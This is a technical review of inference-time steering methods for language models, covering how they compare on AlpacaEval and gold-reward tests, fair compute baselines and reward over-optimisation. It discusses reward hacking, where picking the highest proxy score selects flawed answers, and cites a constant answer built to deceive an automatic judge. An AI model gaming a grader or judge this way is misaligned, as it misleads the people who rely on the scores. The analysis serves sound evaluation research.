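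Chat models give a better test of whether preferences transfer because they already answer instructions. Tree search with the Llama pair improves all five chat models on both graders, although four of them gain less than 0.25 points on the OASST1 reward model. Tulu-2-7b is the most informative case because it had supervised training but no preference tuning. Tree search raises its OASST1 score from −0.13 to 0.72, above the 0.52 of its DPO-tuned version, and UltraRM gives the same ranking.

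This is still indirect evidence, because an instruction-tuned guide could also improve formatting or help an answer end at the right point. The Tulu 2 family would allow a direct test, since its pretrained, supervised and DPO-tuned versions are all public. Researchers could steer a base model with the supervised and pretrained versions to see what learning to answer contributes. Steering the same model with the DPO-tuned and supervised versions would then show what preference tuning adds.

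### What the judges prefer

Features other than length also influence judge models. The AlpacaEval developers warn on their software page, Tatsu Lab's *alpaca-eval*, that judges may favour style over factual accuracy and that the prompts might not represent advanced use. Dubois and colleagues mention that judges also prefer lists and their own outputs. They point out that adding terms to the regression could correct for such features, but the standard score corrects only for length. If a guide favours answers with headings and lists, search can raise the win rate without making the content more useful.

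Scores depend heavily on the choice of judge. Dubois and colleagues compared five models' answers with GPT-4 Turbo's under three judges. An older GPT-4 version won 30.2 percent of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, 20.5 percent with Claude 3 Opus and 34.3 percent with Mistral Large. Mistral Large gave itself a win rate of 45.5 percent, far above the 32.7 and 28.2 percent it received from the other two judges, but it also gave the other models higher win rates. All three judges ranked the five models in the same order, so the ranking seems more reliable than the percentages, although these models differed more in performance than most pairs of decoding methods do.

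Selection among samples can make these biases worse. One leaderboard entry in the study combined a DPO-tuned Mistral model with best-of-16, and its average answer was 28 percent longer than GPT-4 Turbo's. Length control lowered its win rate from 34.9 to 30.0 percent and moved it down eight places. Its developers had ranked the answers with a separate model, so the drop shows that a ranking model and a judge can share a bias toward longer answers even if neither has influenced the other.

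Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, showed that giving the same answer to every prompt could reach a length-controlled win rate of 86.5 percent. They built that answer to deceive the judge. Weak-to-strong search doesn't consult the judge while generating, so it is unlikely to find such an answer by accident. But the result shows that a high win rate can't establish quality by itself, so someone should also read a sample of the winning answers.

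### Do guides and graders share training data?

As with summaries, a guide and a grader with a common source of preferences may overrate the same answers.

The clearest overlap is between the test prompts and the OASST1 reward model, which was trained on OASST1. Ding and colleagues present this as an advantage because the reward model fits the task. The overlap could make its scores more accurate on these prompts than on new ones. But neither guide pair learned from this reward model's scores, so the overlap doesn't obviously favour one search method over another. The test is more independent in this respect than the sentiment and summarisation tests.

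The UltraRM scores in the AlpacaEval experiments need more careful interpretation. UltraRM comes from the project behind UltraFeedback, a large set of preference data labelled by an AI model. Before relying on these scores, it is worth checking whether the developers of Zephyr and Tulu-2-DPO also tuned their models on UltraFeedback. If they did, a higher score would partly show that the guiding models and UltraRM had learned from the same labels. Zhou and colleagues treat UltraRM as an additional check on the win rates but don't examine this possibility.

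The win rates could have a related problem. Tatsu Lab warns on its *AlpacaEval Leaderboard* that GPT-4 and Claude may favour models fine-tuned on their outputs. A guide trained on a GPT-4 model's preferences would tend to select text that GPT-4 Turbo rates highly, whether or not people agree. Human ratings would be the most direct check, but neither paper reports any for instruction following.

### AlpacaEval in 2026

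AlpacaEval is now used more for research than for ranking the best models. According to Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, its latest official leaderboard dates from December 2024 and includes no frontier models from 2026. Zheng and colleagues report that the strongest verified entry in October 2024 already had a length-controlled win rate of 57.5 percent against GPT-4 Turbo's answers. Those answers were therefore no longer a demanding standard.

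Papers on preference tuning still use AlpacaEval, but the test now varies between papers. *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) and *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) both report raw and length-controlled win rates. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2026) keeps the 805 prompts but uses GPT-4.1-mini as judge and compares each tuned model with its own untuned version. With its best method, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters wins 94.8 percent of comparisons. That figure measures improvement over a weak starting model, so it isn't comparable to the 37.9 percent that search achieved against GPT-4 Turbo.

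For precise instructions, researchers increasingly use tests that a program can check. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) describes two of them. IFEval checks requirements such as response length, keywords and output format, and IFBench extends this to a broader range of constraints. Ai2 (2026), which developed IFBench, notes that the independent tester Artificial Analysis includes the test in its overall index of model ability. RLHF Book's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* describes how evaluation of the most capable models has moved further, towards tasks in which a model acts as an agent.

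Human votes are another way to evaluate open-ended answers, but developers can optimise for those too. Willison (2025) quotes Chatbot Arena's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that the version of Llama 4 Maverick it entered was customised for human preference.

Program-checked tests don't measure tone, helpfulness or most of what makes an open-ended answer good, so they can't replace preference judgements for this kind of steering. But they could reveal a side effect that win rates may miss. If a user asks for exactly three sentences and the guide gives fuller answers higher scores, search may select a response that breaks the instruction but that a judge rates highly. Neither search paper includes such a test, although one would require only new prompts and a checking program.

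## Which baselines make a comparison fair

The tables so far compare tree search with unsteered text, best-of-N and beam search. Each comparison measures something different, and its result is reliable only if both methods had similar computation and tuning.

### What each comparison isolates

| Tree search compared with | What both methods share | What a lead would show |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered sampling | Base model | Steering has some effect |
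| Best-of-N with the same guide | Base model and guide | Scoring unfinished responses helps |
| Beam search with the same guide | Base model, guide and scoring of prefixes | The tree helps |
| The base model after direct tuning | Preference data | Search makes better use of the data than training does |
| Best-of-N with a strong reward model | Base model | The guide pair and the search together beat a better judge of finished text |

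Unsteered sampling is the easiest baseline to beat. Just picking the best of several samples raises the average score whenever the guide is even slightly useful, so this comparison gives no information about the search procedure. Zhou et al. and Ding et al. therefore also compare against letting the guide pair choose among 16 complete responses. Any remaining difference must come from scoring and pruning responses before they are finished. Beam search does that too, so a lead over beam search must come from what the tree adds, such as returning to a little-explored prefix.

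Neither paper includes the last baseline in the table, although it matters most to someone choosing a method. On AlpacaEval, a user with enough memory for two 7-billion-parameter guides could instead load UltraRM, which has 13 billion parameters, and use it to rank 16 finished answers. Zhou and colleagues used UltraRM only for grading, but they could also have tested it as a guide because the main scores came from GPT-4 Turbo.

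### Three budgets

Researchers can match methods on the number of tokens the base model generates, the number of prefixes the guide scores, or the elapsed time. Zhou and colleagues match the number of generated tokens by setting N equal to W × K "for fair computational comparisons". The table lists all three measures for a 50-token film review, the length in Ding and colleagues' sentiment test. The last two columns show tree searches with K = 4 that generate as many tokens as best-of-16.

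| | Best-of-16 | Beam search (W = 4, K = 4, L = 5) | Tree search, m iterations | Tree, L = 1, m = 200 | Tree, L = 5, m = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-model tokens | 800 | 800 | m × K × L | 800 | 800 |
| Prefixes scored by the guide | 16 | 160 | m × K | 800 | 160 |
| Base-model steps in sequence | 50 | 50 | m × L | 200 | 200 |
| Pauses for scoring | 1 | 10 | m | 200 | 40 |

Beam search generates as many tokens as best-of-16 but calls the guide ten times as often. These extra calls matter more when the guide is larger, because a model's computation per token is roughly proportional to its number of parameters. A GPT-2 guide pair that stores its earlier calculations processes each new token once, which adds about 3 percent to the computation of an 8-billion-parameter base model. If the pair reprocesses the whole prefix at each call, it processes 4,400 tokens instead of 800, which adds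 about 17 percent.

With two 7-billion-parameter guides and a base model of the same size, scoring a token takes twice as much computation as generating it. Sampling and scoring 16 answers therefore takes about 48 times as much computation as generating one unsteered answer. Scoring takes less time than you would expect from the amount of computation, because the guides can process all the tokens of a chunk at once, whereas the base model generates them one by one.

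Memory can also be a constraint. Ding and colleagues note that their method keeps both the base model and the guide loaded.

### Counting the passes in a tree search

Ding and colleagues estimate that m iterations require m × (1 + K) model passes, with one through the base model and K through the guide in each iteration. One base-model pass is enough to choose K different first tokens, so the estimate can be right for one-token chunks. Longer chunks need more passes because the base model must generate the remaining tokens.

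Suppose there are K = 4 chunks of L = 5 tokens, a chunk length that Ding and colleagues tried for summaries. The first pass supplies the first token of all four chunks. The other four tokens of each chunk require 16 more passes, or four if the hardware processes the chunks as a batch. The total is therefore 17 individual passes or five batched ones, but the formula includes only one. The formula also includes four guide passes, one per chunk, but it should include eight because the guide consists of two models.

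The entropy factor may add passes even when L = 1, because the selection score uses the base model's uncertainty at each child node. If the program measures this uncertainty after the new token, it has to run the base model on every child, although it could reuse the results in later expansions.

The larger problem is that the paper does not state m. With L = 1 and K = 4, a review takes at least 50 iterations, which generate 200 tokens, a quarter of what best-of-16 generates. At 1,000 iterations, the search would generate five times as many tokens as best-of-16. Both are plausible, so the results do not show how tree search compares with best-of-16 or beam search at equal compute. Ding and colleagues compare their method's compute with that of a brute-force search over all possible sequences, which is not a useful reference point because no practical method does that. Their code is public,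 and a log of the tokens generated and prefixes scored per prompt would settle the question.

### Why equal tokens can take unequal time

A graphics processor (GPU) can generate 16 responses in parallel in little more time than one. Tree search benefits less from this because each iteration depends on the result of the previous one. In the table above, both tree searches need 200 base-model steps in sequence, four times as many as best-of-16, and process only four chunks per batch.

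Timings from a related method show the size of such effects. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that selects text block by block to balance several rewards, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. On one GPU, a single response from the paper's 2-billion-parameter base model took 0.32 seconds per 100 tokens. Best-of-16 generated 16 times as many tokens but took only about three times as long, at 1.0 second. Ordinary blockwise decoding, with 16 candidates for every block of 16 tokens, took 3.14 seconds. It generated about as many tokens as best-of-16, so most of the additional time must have come from stopping to score and select blocks. The paper's own method took 3.28 seconds.

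A search can make up for this by using fewer samples. Zhou and colleagues' ablations include a search with W = K = 2, which generates a quarter as many tokens as best-of-16. It still has the higher gold reward in all eight cases:

| Base model | Sentiment: best-of-16 | Sentiment: search with 4 samples | Summaries: best-of-16 | Summaries: search with 4 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt2-large | 4.04 | 4.19 | −0.76 | −0.21 |
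| gpt2-xl | 3.57 | 3.75 | −0.22 | 0.42 |
| Llama-2-7b | 3.12 | 3.24 | 1.08 | 1.56 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.16 | 3.70 | 1.46 | 2.00 |

For a 50-token response, the smaller search scores 40 prefixes and best-of-16 scores 16 full responses. With a guide as small as GPT-2, the 24 extra scores take little compute compared with the 600 base-model tokens saved. This comparison is stronger evidence for pruning than the one at equal tokens, because the extra guide calls can't plausibly explain the advantage.

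The same ablations show why a single value of N is a poor baseline. On gpt2-xl sentiment, the reward rises from 1.77 with one sample to 2.43, 2.96, 3.35 and 3.57 with 2, 4, 8 and 16 samples, so best-of-N was still improving at N = 16. On gpt2-xl summaries, N = 8 and N = 16 both score −0.22, so with this guide doubling the samples no longer helped. A curve of reward against N would let readers compare the methods at the budget they care about.

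### Speculative rejection, a cheaper best-of-N

Ordinary best-of-N also wastes computation, so a fair test of efficiency should use a good implementation of it. In *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*, Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024) observe that best-of-N leaves much of a GPU's memory empty at first, because the responses are still short. Their method begins with far more responses than would fit in memory if all were finished. When the memory is nearly full, a reward model scores the unfinished responses, and the program drops a fixed fraction with the lowest scores. It repeats this until the remaining responses are complete, then returns the one with the highest reward. Unlike beam search, the method never splits a response into several continuations.

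In one example, 1,000 responses were sampled and each was scored after 256 tokens. Stopping every response whose score at that point was lower than the eventual winner's would have saved about 85 percent of the tokens without changing the result. In practice, the winner isn't known in advance, so the cut-off has to be a guess and may discard the best response.

With Llama-3-8B and one of the reward models, speculative rejection on one GPU reached a reward that best-of-N needed between 16 and 32 GPUs to match at a similar speed. Sun and colleagues also had GPT-4 Turbo compare responses with those of best-of-120, the largest best-of-N that fit on one GPU. Averaged over three base models, speculative rejection had a length-controlled win rate of 70.0 percent against best-of-120, and best-of-3840 had 63.0 percent. On Mistral-7B, however, best-of-3840 did better, with 77.2 percent to speculative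 rejection's 73.3.

These results seem to conflict with those of Qiu and colleagues, who found that speculative rejection only tied with best-of-16 when both generated about the same number of tokens. Much of the difference could come from the choice of budget, because speculative rejection uses memory and processing capacity that best-of-N leaves idle, which saves GPUs and time but not necessarily tokens.

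Elapsed time also depends on the inference software, so a timing comparison is fairer when both methods use the same software. Sun and colleagues built an efficient inference system for their own method but ran best-of-N with a standard function from a public library. In a separate test on Mistral-7B, they attribute part of an unexpectedly large speed-up to that library's inefficient handling of the model.

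### Matching by distance from the base model

Researchers can match KL divergence instead of computation, as Mudgal and colleagues did. Zhou and colleagues note that stronger steering "may lead to large KL deviation and over-optimization", and matching computation does not control for that.

The formula that Mudgal and colleagues used for best-of-N has a short derivation. Rank the base model's responses by the guide's score, and let u be the share of them that score lower than a given response. For one random sample, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of N samples, u has density N · uᴺ⁻¹, because the other N − 1 samples must all score lower. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this density. Under best-of-N the average of log u is −1/N, which gives:

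KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

At N = 16 this is 2.77 − 0.94 = 1.84 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The derivation assumes that the N samples are all different and never tie. Researchers often treated the formula as exact until Beirami and colleagues showed in 2024 that it is an upper bound. Son and colleagues use this result in their own estimates.

The refund example from the first section shows why. With only three possible replies, at least two of the four samples in best-of-4 must be identical. The formula gives a divergence of 0.64, but the exact value is 0.52. At N = 100 the formula gives 3.62, but the divergence can't exceed 2.30, its value when the decoder always returns reply C. The bound is probably close for long responses to open-ended prompts, where duplicates are rare, but it is less reliable for short answers or at low temperatures.

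Even a good estimate of the divergence is hard to get for a search, because computing it requires the probability that the search returns a particular response. The search can select the same response from many different sets of candidates, and it must keep the response's early chunks through every round of pruning, so this probability is a sum over an enormous number of possible searches.

For a search that keeps a single prefix, Mudgal and colleagues bounded the divergence by adding up one bound per block. With 16 candidates for each of ten blocks, the total is 18.4 nats, ten times the figure for best-of-16. This sum can greatly overstate the divergence when blocks are short. Suppose a block is one token, and the base model gives two options probabilities of 90 and 10 percent. Choosing the better of two samples produces a divergence of 0.04 nats if the guide scores the rare token higher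 and 0.07 if it scores the common one higher, but the bound is 0.19 in both cases. The sum also doesn't carry over directly to beam search with several prefixes, which compete with one another, or to MCTS, which revisits branches.

Son and colleagues report bounds for this reason. Their experiment used prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset, and its result reverses depending on whether the comparison matches tokens or divergence. The reward in the table is the lower of the average helpfulness and average harmlessness scores. Responses had at most 256 tokens, so the first row is effectively best-of-16.

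| Block length | Candidates per block | Upper bound on KL (nats) | Worst-case reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 16 | 3.0 | 0.80 |
| 16 | 2 | 2.9 | 0.68 |
| 16 | 4 | 9.4 | 0.95 |
| 16 | 16 | 27.7 | 1.27 |

Blockwise decoding with four candidates per block beats best-of-16 while generating about a quarter of the tokens, but with two candidates per block, at nearly the same KL bound as best-of-16, it loses. The bound in the first row is higher than the 1.84 nats for one block, so the calculation apparently counts more than one block per response. A lower figure would make best-of-16 look even better at equal divergence. But the bounds for 16-token blocks are probably looser, which makes blockwise decoding look worse than it is.

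For the two search papers, the average log-probability that the base model gives to each method's final text would be a rough substitute for KL divergence. It is easy to compute when the base model's probabilities are available. It ignores how varied the responses are, but it would show whether one method wins by choosing much less likely text.

### Unequal tuning

Ding and colleagues report tree search's scores from the best of three settings for sentiment and the best of nine combinations of c and chunk length for summaries. They used one setting each for best-of-N and beam search.

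Random variation explains little of the resulting advantage. If all nine combinations were equally good and each average had a standard error of 0.02, the highest would exceed the true value by about 0.03 on average. Ding and colleagues also say they chose the settings for summaries by validation performance, which would remove this inflation if the validation prompts were separate. The remaining advantage is real, because tree search could adapt to each task and model while beam search could not.

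Zhou and colleagues' ablations suggest how much beam search could have gained from a different choice of W and K. They replace W = K = 4 with W = 8 and K = 2, which keeps the number of samples per step at 16. The table compares the resulting change in beam search's reward with tree search's lead in Ding and colleagues' summaries.

| Base model, summaries | Tree search's lead over beam search | Beam search's gain from W = 8, K = 2 |
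|---|---|---|
| gpt2-large | 0.03 | 0.46 |
| gpt2-xl | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Llama-2-7b | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.30 | −0.03 |

The comparison is only approximate because the two columns come from different gold models. It suggests that a better beam width could have erased tree search's lead on the GPT-2 models, but probably not on the Llama models. The Llama results are therefore better evidence for tree search, provided that the computation was similar.

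On sentiment, the two methods also differ in chunk length, with tree search choosing one token at a time and beam search choosing five. Zhou and colleagues had already found that shorter chunks improve beam search on this task, so part of tree search's lead, which is at most 0.43 points, may come from the shorter chunks rather than the tree. The right baseline would be beam search with one-token chunks, which would generate the same 800 tokens and score 800 prefixes, as many as the tree search with 200 iterations.

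In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, the unequal tuning favours emulated fine-tuning instead. With fair tuning, search might have done better on sentiment, where it lost, and it won on summaries despite the disadvantage. It would be fairest to try the same number of settings for every method, choose among them on one set of prompts and report the results on another.

### Tuning the base model directly

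Researchers can also use the guide's training labels to tune the large model itself, as Ding and colleagues did with DPO for the sentiment task. The gold rewards are:

| Base model | Tree search | Direct tuning with DPO | DPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt2-large | 4.84 | 5.01 | 0.17 |
| gpt2-xl | 4.50 | 4.86 | 0.36 |
| Llama-2-7b | 4.50 | 4.43 | −0.07 |
| Llama-3-8B | 4.78 | 4.82 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.79 | 4.88 | 0.09 |

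The tuned model leads on four of five models, but only the two GPT-2 leads are above 0.1. Ding and colleagues describe tree search as highly competitive "without requiring any supervised fine-tuning". The large model needs no supervised fine-tuning, but the GPT-2 model that guides it went through both supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

The scores don't account for how much computation each response takes. A tuned model can write a review in a single pass of 50 tokens, whereas tree search generates and scores several candidates in every iteration. With that much computation, one could also sample 16 responses from the tuned model and use the guide to choose among them. Neither paper tests this combination.

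Training takes computation upfront. A training step takes about three times as much computation per token as reading the text. Suppose the training data contain P pairs of responses, each response about as long as those users will request. One round of supervised training on both responses in each pair takes about as much computation as reading 6P responses. One round of DPO takes about as much as reading 8P, because the untuned model has to read them too. The total, 14P, is close to the computation needed to generate 15 extra samples for each of P prompts. By this rough estimate, direct tuning takes less computation overall than the extra sampling after about P responses to users.

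This ignores the prompts, failed training runs and the smaller amount of compute needed to tune the guide. It also assumes that the user has access to the model's weights and hardware that can train it. Training often takes far more memory than running the model.

There is less evidence on the harder tasks. Zhou and colleagues write that their search nearly matches direct tuning on summaries, but they show those results only in a plot. They tested no directly tuned models on AlpacaEval because they considered it nearly impossible to reproduce the training of Zephyr and Tulu exactly. Ding and colleagues give a direct comparison only for sentiment.

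A third option is to train the base model on text produced by a search. Son and colleagues did this with responses to 16,000 prompts. The trained model reached a worst-case reward of 1.00, compared with 1.27 for the search and 0.80 for best-of-16, and it generated text as fast as the unsteered model. For repeated use, such a model is a more demanding baseline than unsteered sampling.

### Two studies with opposite results

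Son and colleagues' results favour searching before the response is complete. Their method trains a value function to predict each reward, and at every block it gives more weight to whichever quality is doing worst. With equal weights for helpfulness and harmlessness, four candidates per block still scored 0.82, compared with 0.71 for best-of-16 over complete responses, so the weighting doesn't explain the advantage.

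However, these scores come from the reward models that supplied the value function's training targets. When GPT-4o judged the responses instead, the advantage nearly disappeared. With equal weights and 16 candidates, blockwise decoding beat the unsteered model on the worse of the two qualities in 57.6 percent of cases, compared with 57.0 percent for best-of-16 using the reward models directly. With 1,024 prompts, each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the difference is within sampling error. Son and colleagues' full method reached 59.1 percent, and best-of-16 ranked by helpfulness alone reached 58.5. Such tests should therefore include best-of-N with a strong reward model, because a better judge of finished text may provide much of the benefit of searching early.

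Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, found no benefit from search at all. Their guide was a process reward model (PRM), which estimates whether each step of a solution is on the way to a correct answer. They tested a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model from the Qwen2.5 family on 23 sets of problems:

| Method | Average accuracy | Tokens generated (millions) |
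|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8 | 72.7% | 82 |
| Best of six samples at each step | 71.6% | 56 |
| Beam search, four prefixes with six samples each | 71.9% | 210 |
| MCTS | 71.2% | 894 |

Beam search generated about two and a half times as many tokens as best-of-8, and MCTS about eleven times as many. Both were slightly less accurate than best-of-8, but the differences are not statistically significant. The lower average for MCTS comes from a single set of multiple-choice questions, on which it scored 31.7 percent and best-of-8 scored 74.0. Without that set, MCTS would lead by 73.0 to 72.6 percent, a small gain for so much more computation.

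Cinquin and colleagues blame the PRM that guides the search. Its scores correlated with correctness at about 0.5 near the end of a solution, but only at about 0.37 ten steps earlier. Beam search relies on those early scores, while best-of-8 uses only the last one. Their version of MCTS avoids the problem by completing a solution in every iteration and scoring only the end, which is also why it needs so much compute. It still relies on the PRM to identify a correct answer, and the PRM often failed to do so. At least one of the eight samples was correct for 79.8 percent of problems, but best-of-8 solved seven percentage points fewer.

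The studies probably differ for several reasons. Son and colleagues trained their value functions on the base model's own responses and measured success with the same rewards. In mathematics, a high PRM score doesn't help if the answer is wrong. Tone can also improve a little with each block, whereas one wrong step can ruin a whole mathematical solution. Even Son and colleagues found that blocks of 16 or 32 tokens worked better than shorter ones on UltraFeedback, perhaps because their value functions could not reliably distinguish very short continuations.

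The choice of baseline also explains why the mathematics result looks so different from the 10 to 40 percent gains that Wei and colleagues describe as routine for tree search on mathematics and code. Those gains are over greedy decoding, which generates one answer. Cinquin and colleagues compare tree search with selection among eight answers, which already provides much of the benefit of extra computation.

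## When a higher reward score stops meaning a better response

A decoder that returns the response with the highest guide score favours good responses, but also those whose scores are too high. Over-optimisation means raising the guide score past the point where true quality stops rising or starts to fall. Many papers call this reward hacking.

### Why the winning score is usually too high

Suppose the true rewards of the base model's responses follow a standard normal distribution, and the guide's score is the true reward plus an independent error with the same distribution. The response chosen by best-of-16 then has an average score of 2.50. True reward and error contribute equally to the spread of the scores, so on average half of the 2.50 is error and the response's true reward is 1.25. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025)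 compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth.

Errors like these make the score too high, but extra samples still help. Quality falls only if the guide makes large errors on the replies it scores highest. Suppose instead that the guide scores 99 percent of replies to the refund prompt exactly, but gives a score of 5 to the other 1 percent, which contain an invented refund date and each have a true reward of −3.

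| N | Normal errors: guide's score | Normal errors: true reward | Invented dates: guide's score | Invented dates: true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.05 | −0.03 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.19 | 0.87 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 2.25 | 1.06 |
| 64 | 3.31 | 1.66 | 3.60 | −0.19 |
| 256 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 4.83 | −2.56 |

When some replies contain invented dates, the true reward peaks at 1.11 with 11 samples and then falls sharply as more are drawn. A set of 256 samples has a 92 percent chance of including at least one reply with an invented date, and the guide ranks such a reply first. The same guide ranks 98 percent of random pairs of replies correctly, so high accuracy on ordinary comparisons does not prevent this failure.

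*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model is optimal for best-of-N at any N if it ranks every response correctly. So if response quality declines as N grows, the reward model must have ranked some responses incorrectly. Wrong spacing between scores can't cause the decline if their order is correct.

### The rise and fall in experiments

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure this pattern systematically, using the kind of gold-reward test that the two search papers later adopted. A gold model with 6 billion parameters labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers trained smaller reward models, or proxies, on these labels, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score. With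 d as the square root of the KL divergence from the base model, two formulas fitted the results:

best-of-N: gold reward = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d · (α − β · log d)

Here α sets the initial gain and β sets how quickly it shrinks (this β is unrelated to the KL penalty). For best-of-N, the gold reward peaks at α²/(4β), when d = α/(2β). With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the reward peaks at 1.0 at 4 nats of divergence, or about 150 samples. Doubling β halves the peak reward and moves the peak to 1 nat, or about six samples. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results of a run with 60,000.

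Larger proxies allowed more optimisation before the decline. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Replacing the base model with one of 6 billion parameters had little effect on the divergence at the peak or the gap between proxy and gold scores. This suggests that a stronger base model doesn't make up for a weak guide in weak-to-strong search.

Gao and colleagues point out that independent, normally distributed errors would never make the gold reward fall. They attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in training, the proxy may keep giving higher scores to longer answers well after the extra length stops helping.

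The peak also depends on how many comparisons the guide learned from. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) analyses a simple model in which responses have independent normal rewards with standard deviation σ. Selection with a KL divergence of K can then raise the average reward by at most σ√(2K). The data impose another limit, because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the highest of 2M such rewards averages at most σ√(2 log 2M). Once K exceeds about log 2M, the data can't support any further gain from selection.

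To test this, they used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained each proxy on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, they found the N, up to 8,192, that gave the highest gold reward. This peak reward grew in line with √(log M), which rises by only 40 percent over that range of M. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost equally well, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth.

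Guides tuned with DPO behave similarly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and related methods, with GPT-4 win rates in place of gold rewards. A length correction during training did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, which is a concern when the guide is a GPT-2 model.

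### Coverage and pessimism

Huang and colleagues explain the decline of best-of-N with two quantities. One is the guide's error ε, the root-mean-square difference between its scores and the true rewards on responses from the base model. The other is coverage, which compares the base model with a target model that gives better responses:

coverage = average under the target of (target probability / base probability)

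In the refund example, a target that always gives reply C has a coverage of 10, because the base model gives that reply 10 percent of the time. The optimal solution at β = 1 has a coverage of 1.8. A high coverage means the base model rarely gives the replies that the target gives.

Best-of-N can make a response at most N times as likely as it was under the base model. If the guide's errors happen to lie on those responses, the mean squared error among selected responses can reach N · ε². With rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants, best-of-N therefore falls short of the target by at most about:

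coverage · log(1/ε) / N + ε · √N

More samples shrink the first term, because a good response is more likely to be among them, but they increase the second, which is the loss from the guide's errors. With ε = 0.05, that loss is 0.2 at N = 16 and 1.0, the whole range of rewards, at N = 400. These are worst-case values, but Huang and colleagues construct problems where the loss does grow this way.

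Even with the best N, the guarantee is only about the cube root of coverage · ε², while the theoretical limit for any method is about the square root of the same product. With a coverage of 10 and ε = 0.01, the guarantee is about 0.10 and the limit is about 0.03, again leaving out constants and logarithms.

Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, reaches that limit with separate settings for computation and caution. It samples N responses and weights each by max(0, (score − λ)/β), with λ chosen so that the weights average one. It then accepts responses at random with probabilities proportional to their weights, and returns the first one accepted. No weight can exceed 1 + R/β, where R is the range of the guide's scores. If β is a tenth of that range, a reply that the base model gives 1 percent of the time can be returned at most 11 percent of the time, however large N is, whereas best-of-256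 returned the invented refund date 92 percent of the time.

Huang and colleagues compared the methods on questions with checkable answers. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy for Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft language model, with up to 8,192 samples.

| Reward model | GSM8K: best-of-N | GSM8K: pessimism | MMLU: best-of-N | MMLU: pessimism | MATH: best-of-N | MATH: pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
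| OASST, 1.4B | −5.6 | 0.9 | −5.6 | −0.7 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Gemma, 2B | 4.1 | 5.6 | 7.6 | 14.3 | 15.4 | 18.4 |
| Llama, 3B | 12.1 | 12.0 | 25.4 | 24.5 | 41.7 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM, 7B | 13.1 | 12.4 | 16.2 | 21.1 | 21.7 | 26.7 |

Pessimism helps most clearly on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where best-of-N with the weakest reward model does worse than no selection. The margins of error are about 1 point on GSM8K but 4 to 6 points on the other two tests, so many of the differences could be due to chance. The comparison also favours pessimism, because the researchers chose the best β for it but fixed N at 8,192 for best-of-N, which in some cases is far beyond the N at which best-of-N performs best.

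### Why win rates lead to a different verdict

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion about best-of-N by measuring success differently. Sriraman and Block argue that average reward means little when reward models are trained only on comparisons. Doubling every score leaves best-of-N's choices unchanged but can greatly change the squared error. They therefore measure a method by its win rate against the base model, and the guide by the share of random pairs it ranks wrongly. For the guide that overrates invented dates, that share is 2 percent.

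By this standard, best-of-N with the right N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor among methods that only sample and score responses. But it gets worse when N is too large, because it can make a misranked response up to N times as likely.

Sriraman and Block remove this problem by sampling N responses and picking one at random from the top 1/M by guide score. With M = 16 and N = 256, their method picks from the top 16. More samples make the cut-off more precise without making the selection stricter. In the invented-date example, at most about 16 percent of the selected replies contain an invented date as N grows, and the average true reward approaches 1.23, above best-of-N's peak of 1.11. M still needs careful tuning, because at M = 100 almost all the replies in the top hundredth would contain invented dates.

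The two papers don't contradict each other, because a win rate doesn't measure the size of a loss. If a method's response is one point better than the base model's 98 percent of the time and 100 points worse the other 2 percent, the method wins 98 percent of comparisons but lowers the average reward by 1.02. Huang and colleagues' proof that best-of-N is suboptimal relies on rare responses with large errors, which barely affect a win rate. When every answer is simply right or wrong, win rate and average reward are equivalent, and both papers find well-tuned best-of-N close to optimal. Which measure to use depends on whether a rare but very bad response matters more than an ordinary loss, as it clearly does for medical advice but may not for the tone of a film review.

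The win-rate guarantee is weaker for tests such as AlpacaEval, where the opponent is another model. It worsens in proportion to the largest ratio, across all responses, of the opponent's probability to the base model's. That ratio could be enormous for long answers by GPT-4 Turbo.

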